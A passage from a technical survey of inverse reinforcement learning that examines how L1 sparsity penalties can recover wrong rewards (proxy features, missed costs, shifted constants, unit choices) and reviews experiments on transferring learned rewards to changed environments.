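All these methods need a designer to supply component properties or state variables. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, consider it impossible to specify every relevant feature in advance for real-world tasks, and have people teach a robot the features separately. Features could also come from a language model.

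Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a short Python program, which can define whatever features it needs. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads some demonstrations and writes an initial set of reward programs.
2. A score measures how well each program gives high rewards to the demonstrator's states and low rewards to states from random behaviour.
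3. The model revises programs, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, after seeing examples of states that they score badly. The best programs survive to the next round.
4. On some tasks, an agent trains on the best program, and its trajectories join the negative examples.

Step 4 resembles the rounds of Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm.

On BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with instructions such as opening two doors in order, eight demonstrations per task were enough to produce programs that perfectly separated the demonstrator's states from other states in held-out data. An agent trained on one program for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns a neural-network reward, reached 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task.

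The score does not penalise long programs or programs that mention many properties. Sapora and colleagues say that the code format has an implicit regularising effect and that the language model has strong prior knowledge. If a distractor separates the training states, only that prior knowledge or a later counterexample will remove it. They included three tasks of their own design in case the model had already seen the public ones. On one of these, opening a matching door, the agent succeeded 35% of the time with the learned reward and 79% with the true reward. On another, it succeeded only 9% of the time with either reward. Two results are too few to show that the prior knowledge fails on unfamiliar tasks, but such tasks are worth testing further, preferably with newer models than the GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B used in their robot experiments.

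The experimenters also helped the method find a sparse reward. Because BabyAI tasks end on success, they treated only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example. They gave GAIL the same help, but this choice builds in the information that the reward lies at the end of the path, which is much of what any learner would otherwise need a sparsity penalty to find.

When a program separates the states well but an agent learns slowly from it, Sapora and colleagues ask the model to rewrite the reward so that it rises steadily along the demonstrations. This greatly improved learning on the two-door task. The rewritten reward closely resembles the one that L1 minimisation produced for the ten-state corridor, which rose unevenly towards the goal. Intermediate rewards make training easier, but someone reading the program to learn what the demonstrator wanted can't tell which terms describe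 the goal and which only guide the agent.

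## Wrong rewards that sparsity lets through

Every method in the last few sections prefers rewards with few parts. Anyone who then treats the result as the demonstrator's actual goal is relying on four premises:

1. The intended reward is sparse.
2. It is sparse in the representation the designer chose, whether that is a table of states or a list of features.
3. Minimising the L1 norm finds the sparsest reward that fits the behaviour.
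4. The sparsest reward that fits is the intended one.

Published guarantees don't establish these premises. Komanduru and Honorio, for example, guarantee only that the observed policy is optimal for the returned reward. Each premise can fail, and usually nothing in the training environment reveals the failure.

### Rewards with many levels

Take a line of five states with γ = 0.5 and a demonstrator that wants to be as far right as possible, so that its reward is (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). It always moves right. The total margin in Ng and Russell's linear program is

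−2R₁ − R₂ − 0.5R₃ − 0.25R₄ + 3.75R₅.

The next table shows what the program returns with Rmax = 1 and where an agent with that reward would settle if state 5 were closed off. The demonstrator would settle in state 4.

| λ | Reward returned | Where the agent settles |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | (−1, −1, −1, −1, 1) | anywhere |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | (−1, −1, −1, 0, 1) | state 4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | (−1, −1, 0, 0, 1) | state 3 or 4 |
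| 1 to 2 | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | state 2, 3 or 4 |
| 2 to 3.75 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | anywhere |

The agent does what the demonstrator would do only when λ is between 0.25 and 0.5. If state 4 is also closed off, the demonstrator settles in state 3, but an agent with that reward is indifferent among the remaining states. Apart from the exact values of λ at which the program's solution changes, no penalty weight makes the agent match the demonstrator under both closures. The intended reward has five levels, but the solutions are corners whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, so they have at most three.

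Preferences about speed, distance or comfort often come in degrees like this, but they can still be simple. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that a reward with few zeros can be easy to understand if it has some other regular structure. The reward in this example is the agent's position minus 1, so a designer who had listed position as a feature would need only one weight.

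### Sparse in which representation?

Two sets of features can express the same preferences and still yield different goals under an L1 penalty. On the three-state line, two "step" features can replace the three state markers. One is 1 in states 2 and 3, and the other is 1 only in state 3. With weights a and b, the reward table is (0, a, a + b). Adding a constant to every state's reward changes no margin, so these two features can express every set of preferences that the three markers can.

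The margins a + 0.5b, a + 1.5b and b add up to 2a + 3b. With each weight between −1 and 1, the two representations give the following rewards.

| λ | Penalty on state markers | Penalty on step features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−1, −1, 1): reach state 3 | (0, 1, 2): go as far right as possible |
| 1.5 | (−1, 0, 1): go as far right as possible | (0, 1, 2): go as far right as possible |
| 2.5 | (0, 0, 1): reach state 3 | (0, 0, 1): reach state 3 |

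At λ = 0.5, the inferred reward depends on the list of features. Suppose a driver cares about how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing. The reward needs weights of 1 and −1 if the list contains the two cars' speeds, but only one weight if it contains the closing speed. Replacing a list of features with another that can express the same rewards is called a change of basis. Some changes of basis are rotations, which preserve the squared L2 norm of the weights but can change the L1 norm.

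The sparsity assumption is most reasonable when the designer chose each feature because somebody might care about it for its own sake, since the feature list then reflects knowledge about the demonstrator. Raw sensor readings and automatically generated polynomials reflect much less of this knowledge, and there is little reason to expect a goal to depend on only a few of them.

Minimising the L1 norm can miss the sparsest reward even in a suitable representation, as it did on the ten-state corridor, where one non-zero entry would have been enough. The sparsest reward can also be wrong, even when the program finds it.

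### A missed cost

Suppose the intended reward on the three-state line is (0, −0.6, 1), so the demonstrator wants to reach state 3 but dislikes passing through state 2. The margins are 0.2, 1.8 and 1.6, so the demonstrator always moves right. For λ between 2 and 3, the linear program returns (0, 0, 1), which also makes moving right optimal everywhere.

If we add a detour from state 1 to state 3 through two new states with zero reward, the detour takes three moves. State 3 is worth 2 to an agent that stays there, so from state 1 the detour is worth 0.5³ × 2 = 0.25 under either reward. The old route is worth 0.5(R₂ + R₃).

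| Reward | Old route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, (0, −0.6, 1) | 0.2 | 0.25 | detour |
| Recovered, (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | old route |

An agent trained on the recovered reward keeps to the old route. It scores 0.2 by the demonstrator's own standard, when it could have scored 0.25.

A negative reward of any size between 0.5 and 1 in state 2 would have the same effect as 0.6. If it is below 1, the demonstrator still moves right in the original environment, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the negative reward. Similarly, someone who crosses a flower bed because it is the only way to the gate behaves just like someone who doesn't care about flowers. If the negative reward is above 0.5, the demonstrator prefers the detour in the new environment.

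A smaller λ would not have helped either. The margin at state 1 is one eighth of the margin at state 3 under the intended reward, but at least half of it under every non-zero reward that the program returns, at any λ. More data would not correct the missed cost, because the example assumes that the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy exactly.

### A shifted zero

As an earlier section showed, the rewards (−1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) differ only by a constant, but if the agent can quit for a value of 0, it quits in states 1 and 2 under the first and continues under the second. Suppose the intended reward is (−1, −1, 0), perhaps because each step is tiring. The L1 penalty is smaller for (0, 0, 1), whose median entry is zero, so the trained agent continues in states where the demonstrator would have quit.

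Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) remark in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the optimal policy. This is true when the agent acts forever or for a fixed number of steps, but it can fail when the agent's choices determine when the episode ends.

Potential shaping, which Jenner and Gleave use to define equivalent rewards, shows why. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. This changes an agent's return by an amount that depends only on its starting state, so its preferences between policies stay the same. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to every reward is the same as setting Φ to −2 in every state, because 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1. But in an episode that ends, Φ has to be 0 in the final state. To keep the agent's preferences unchanged, the designer would therefore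 have to add 2 to the reward for quitting, which isn't possible when the value of quitting is fixed at 0.

The same thing can happen without a quit button. Suppose that in deployment the episode ends when the agent reaches state 3 and collects its reward once. Under the reward (c, c, c + 1), moving right from state 2 is worth c + 0.5(c + 1), while wandering between states 1 and 2 forever is worth 2c, so moving right is better only if c is below 1. The reward (2, 2, 3) fits the original demonstration as well as (0, 0, 1) does, but it makes moving right worth 3.5 and wandering worth 4, so the agent avoids the goal to keep collecting reward.

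In this case the L1 penalty happens to pick a safe constant, because it sets the reward of the ordinary states to zero. A user can't rely on that, because a demonstration without endings contains no information about how much the demonstrator values ending compared with continuing.

### A proxy for the intended feature

Sparse feature weights have a similar problem when two features rise and fall together. Suppose a driver wants to keep away from pedestrians, and the pedestrians in all the demonstrations are on the pavement. The features include distance from the nearest pedestrian, which is the intended feature, and distance from the pavement, which is a proxy. Compared with an alternative policy, the driver collects 1.0 more of the intended feature and 1.2 more of the proxy.

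With an L1 penalty on the weights and each weight between −1 and 1, the program is to maximise

1.0w₁ + 1.2w₂ − λ(|w₁| + |w₂|).

A feature keeps its weight as long as its gap is larger than λ. Below λ = 1.0 both features have a weight of 1, and above 1.2 both have a weight of 0. Between 1.0 and 1.2, only the proxy keeps its weight. A user who raises λ until one feature is left will conclude that the driver cares about pavements, and an agent trained on that reward has no reason to avoid a pedestrian who steps into the road.

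Either feature alone would explain the comparison, and the two explanations are equally sparse. The L1 penalty favors the feature with the larger gap because it needs a smaller weight, but the size of the gap need not reflect what the driver wants. More demonstrations on the same roads would measure the gaps more accurately, but the penalty would still favor the proxy. Demonstrations on a road where the two features favor different choices would help.

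Baimukashev and colleagues rank features by how well each one predicts the probability of a trajectory. Their rule is open to the same error. It scores features one at a time, so a proxy will rank above the intended feature if it tracks the demonstrator's behaviour more closely.

### Units and standardisation

If the distance from pedestrians is measured in half-metres instead of metres, its values double and its gap becomes 2.0. As λ rises, the proxy now drops out first, at 1.2, and only the intended feature is left between 1.2 and 2.0. The penalty therefore selects the intended feature instead of the proxy, although only the units have changed.

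A feature's units would matter even without a penalty. Each weight has a limit of 1, so doubling a feature's values doubles the maximum reward it can provide.

The usual remedy is to standardise the features, dividing each one by its standard deviation, so that the result doesn't depend on whether a feature was measured in metres or feet. The separate tolerances that Dudík and colleagues recommend serve the same purpose. One advantage of Baimukashev and colleagues' rule is that an F-statistic for a single feature doesn't depend on its units. In inverse reinforcement learning, however, standardising requires choosing which states to calculate the standard deviation over, and that choice can determine which feature the penalty selects.

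| States used | Standard deviations (intended, proxy) | Gaps after scaling | Last feature left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.2 | proxy |
| The demonstrations | 0.2 and 0.6 | 5.0 and 2.0 | intended |

In the second row, the driver keeps a nearly constant distance from pedestrians, so dividing that feature by its small standard deviation enlarges it. People often control closely what they care about, which is a possible reason to use the demonstrations for standardisation. But a feature can also be nearly constant because the road leaves no choice, and standardisation would enlarge that feature just as much.

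Standardising also causes problems with rare events. A collision marker that is 1 in one state out of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so standardising multiplies it by 100. The same collision reward then needs a weight only a hundredth as large, so its L1 penalty is very small. If no collision occurs in the data, standardising divides by zero. Rescaling features one by one also leaves the basis unchanged, so features that were state markers are still state markers.

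### Why lasso guarantees do not carry over

Statisticians have proved that an L1 penalty can find exactly the right features in regression, and one might hope to borrow their theorems. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, studies the lasso when each observation is an outcome Y = x·β plus random noise, and only s of the p coefficients in β are non-zero. For independent Gaussian features on a common scale, the lasso finds the right coefficients and their signs with high probability in large problems once the number of observations exceeds roughly

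2s log(p − s) + s + 1.

With 1,000 candidate features, 5 of which matter, that is about 75 observations. A similar guarantee for inverse reinforcement learning would support both the third and fourth premises, but the theorem relies on two conditions that demonstrations don't satisfy.

Guarantees for L1 recovery assume, among other things, that the learner has measured outcomes, but optimal behaviour supplies only inequalities. For the earlier demonstrator with the reward (0, −0.6, 1), the margins at states 1 and 3 are 0.2 and 1.6. If the learner could measure these margins, it would know that the reward has the form (c + 0.6, c, c + 1.6). The L1 norm is smallest when the median entry is zero, so c = −0.6. Minimising the L1 norm subject to measured equations, which is known as basis pursuit, would therefore recover the intended reward exactly. From behaviour alone, the learner knows only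 that the margins aren't negative, and minimising the L1 norm sets the negative reward in state 2 to zero.

The other condition is that irrelevant features are only weakly correlated with relevant ones. *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit Denoising* (2018) gives a standard version, called the irrepresentability condition. For each irrelevant feature, one predicts it from the relevant ones by least squares and multiplies each coefficient by the sign of the corresponding relevant feature's true weight. The sum of these products must not exceed 1 in absolute value. Wainwright's theorem for fixed features requires the absolute value to be strictly below 1 and all features to be scaled to the same length.

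Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a true weight of 1, and a distractor has a correlation of 0.6 with both. The correlations sum to 1.2, so the condition fails. The next table shows the lasso's weights with unlimited noise-free data. The last column shows the linear program's weights when the demonstrator's gaps on the three features are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. These gaps equal the features' covariances with the outcome in the regression, where every feature has a variance of 1.

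| λ | Lasso | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | (0, 0, 0.10) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 0.5 | (0.29, 0.29, 0.36) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 0.1 | (0.86, 0.86, 0.07) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The lasso picks the distractor first and never returns the two right features alone at any positive λ. But as λ falls, the relevant features explain more of the outcome, which leaves less for the distractor to explain, and its weight shrinks towards zero. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) describes the general pattern, in which the lasso can't select exactly the right set when the condition fails, but under weaker conditions it selects the right features plus a limited number of extra ones.

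The linear program doesn't recover in this way. It gives positive weight to every feature with a positive gap. Because it isn't fitted to an outcome, the distractor keeps its full weight even at λ = 0, although the other two features already explain the behaviour.

The correlations are also harder to avoid than in regression, where an experimenter can sometimes choose which values of x to measure. In inverse reinforcement learning, the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy determine those values. For a reward table, the coefficients of each margin inequality add up to zero, so the column of coefficients for any one state is minus the sum of the other columns. If the intended reward is (0, 1, 2), the total in the irrepresentability condition is −2. Even with measured margins, the L1 penalty would return the shifted table (−1, 0, 1), which gives the same preferences as the intended reward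 but has the wrong support.

Maximum-entropy methods are closer to regression because they fit measured feature expectations and weigh features against each other as explanations of the same behaviour. A version of these theorems might hold for them, but it would still require demonstrations in which the relevant features vary separately from the irrelevant ones.

### In defence of sparse rewards

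A sparse reward is easier to check, which is a substantial advantage when the alternative is unreadable. Jenner and Gleave use an L1 penalty for this purpose, searching among the shaped versions of a finished reward for the one with the smallest average absolute value. They tested the method on a 10×10 grid with a single rewarded square. After they added several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, the method recovered something close to the original reward. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy even after this processing, which they take as a sign that those rewards contain real errors.

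This use of the penalty avoids most of the problems above because it chooses only among rewards that are equivalent under all transition dynamics. Rewriting (−1, −1, 1) as (0, 0, 2) only makes the table easier to read, if the agent can't end the episode, whereas replacing (0, −0.6, 1) with (0, 0, 1) changes the agent's preferences. A user can therefore settle the preferences on other evidence first, then apply the penalty to present them. Jenner and Gleave also suggest showing the reader several versions, simplified by different criteria, since sparsity is only one way to make a reward clear.

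Sparsity protects against distractors that vary independently of the goal, as the Laplace prior did in the objectworld and FIRL's small trees did on the highway. A distractor that appears by chance in a few demonstrations tends to have a small gap, so a penalty removes it, but the penalty can keep a proxy for the goal because its gap is large.

The best reply is that a sparse reward is a starting point, which demonstrations in other environments can correct. On the three-state line they can do so completely. Give the demonstrator a second way out of state 1: a jump that lands in state 3 with probability x and otherwise leaves it where it was. Setting R₁ to 0 and R₃ to 1 only fixes the constant and the scale. Jumping until it works is then worth 2x/(1 + x), and walking is worth 0.5(1 + R₂). A demonstrator that doesn't mind state 2 starts to jump when x passes 1/3. One with a cost of 0.6 there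 starts at 1/9. Watching the demonstrator jump at x = 0.2 is therefore enough to exclude (0, 0, 1), and finding the exact switching point gives

R₂ = 4x/(1 + x) − 1,

which determines the whole reward up to scale and a constant.

The detour from the earlier example would be a weaker test because it adds new states with unknown rewards. If the demonstrator takes it, a reward of −0.5 in state 2 would be just enough to explain the choice, but so would a reward of 0.5 in the first new state, and both explanations have the same L1 norm.

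### Tests under changed dynamics

Several research groups have tested how well learned rewards transfer by using them to train new agents in changed environments. None of the experiments below varies a sparsity penalty, so they don't show how sparsity affects transfer.

Fu and colleagues compared rewards that depend only on the state with rewards that could also depend on the action. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the learner's and extracts a reward from it. In random worlds with 16 states, the state-only reward matched the true one up to a constant and led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. The reward that could depend on actions did little better than random behaviour. When the researchers moved the opening in a maze wall to the other side, only the state-only reward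 consistently led the agent to the goal. They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 315 for an agent trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the healthy ant.

The ant result may be fragile, because *f-IRL* (2020) ran AIRL on the same task and couldn't match the published performance. In *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a maximum-entropy reward learned in one layout of four connected rooms had no effect on learning in modified layouts.

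Fu and colleagues also prove that a state-only reward learned in a single environment can transfer to all dynamics. This doesn't contradict the missed cost, because their demonstrator makes random mistakes, and the learner can infer the size of the margins from how often each mistake occurs. A demonstrator that never errs, or whose errors follow some other pattern, doesn't give the learner this information. The theorem also requires that every two states be linked by a chain in which consecutive states share a predecessor, as they are on the three-state line. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces this requirement with a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities.

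With a finite number of demonstrations, even two environments may not be enough to rule out a wrong reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a world with two states, where the demonstrator earns 1 in one state and nothing in the other. The demonstrator's actions have no effect in one training environment and only a slight effect in the other, so a reward of −1 instead of 1 fits both sets of demonstrations almost perfectly. An agent with this flipped reward does badly in a third environment, where it can choose whether to stay in the good state. An L1 penalty would not help, because a reward and its negative have the same norm and the same support.

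How well a learned reward transfers depends on how much the environments differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this by the angle between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected, and they prove that a larger angle gives better transfer. In their test, two demonstrators crossed a grid with the wind from different directions. The learned reward worked better under a third wind direction and with the controls rearranged when the wind in the demonstrations was stronger. They also kept the L1 norm of the reward at 1 or less, but this only set its scale.

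In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch the demonstrator. They generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrated trajectories from a set of ten environments, and tested the results in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst shortfall in the demonstrator's objective, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the middle column, the training environments all differ from one another to a similar degree, while in the last column some are close to each other and others are isolated.

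| What the learner did | Uniformly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learned a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Learned a reward from all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned a reward from environments it chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse in new ones than copying the demonstrator's actions, although transfer is the main reason to learn a reward. Using several environments cut the shortfall by more than four fifths in the middle column. Choosing them carefully mattered mostly when some were much more informative than others. Villin and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrations removes the error from reward features that none of the training environments reveal.

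In a further test with 100 mazes, their method often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. These were informative because the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the remaining squares. With an L1 penalty, the learner assumes that most states are neutral, and a blocked maze lets it test that assumption. On the three-state line, closing off state 3 would provide the same test. A demonstrator with the reward (0, 0, 1) would wander between states 1 and 2, while one with (0, −0.6, 1) would favour state 1.
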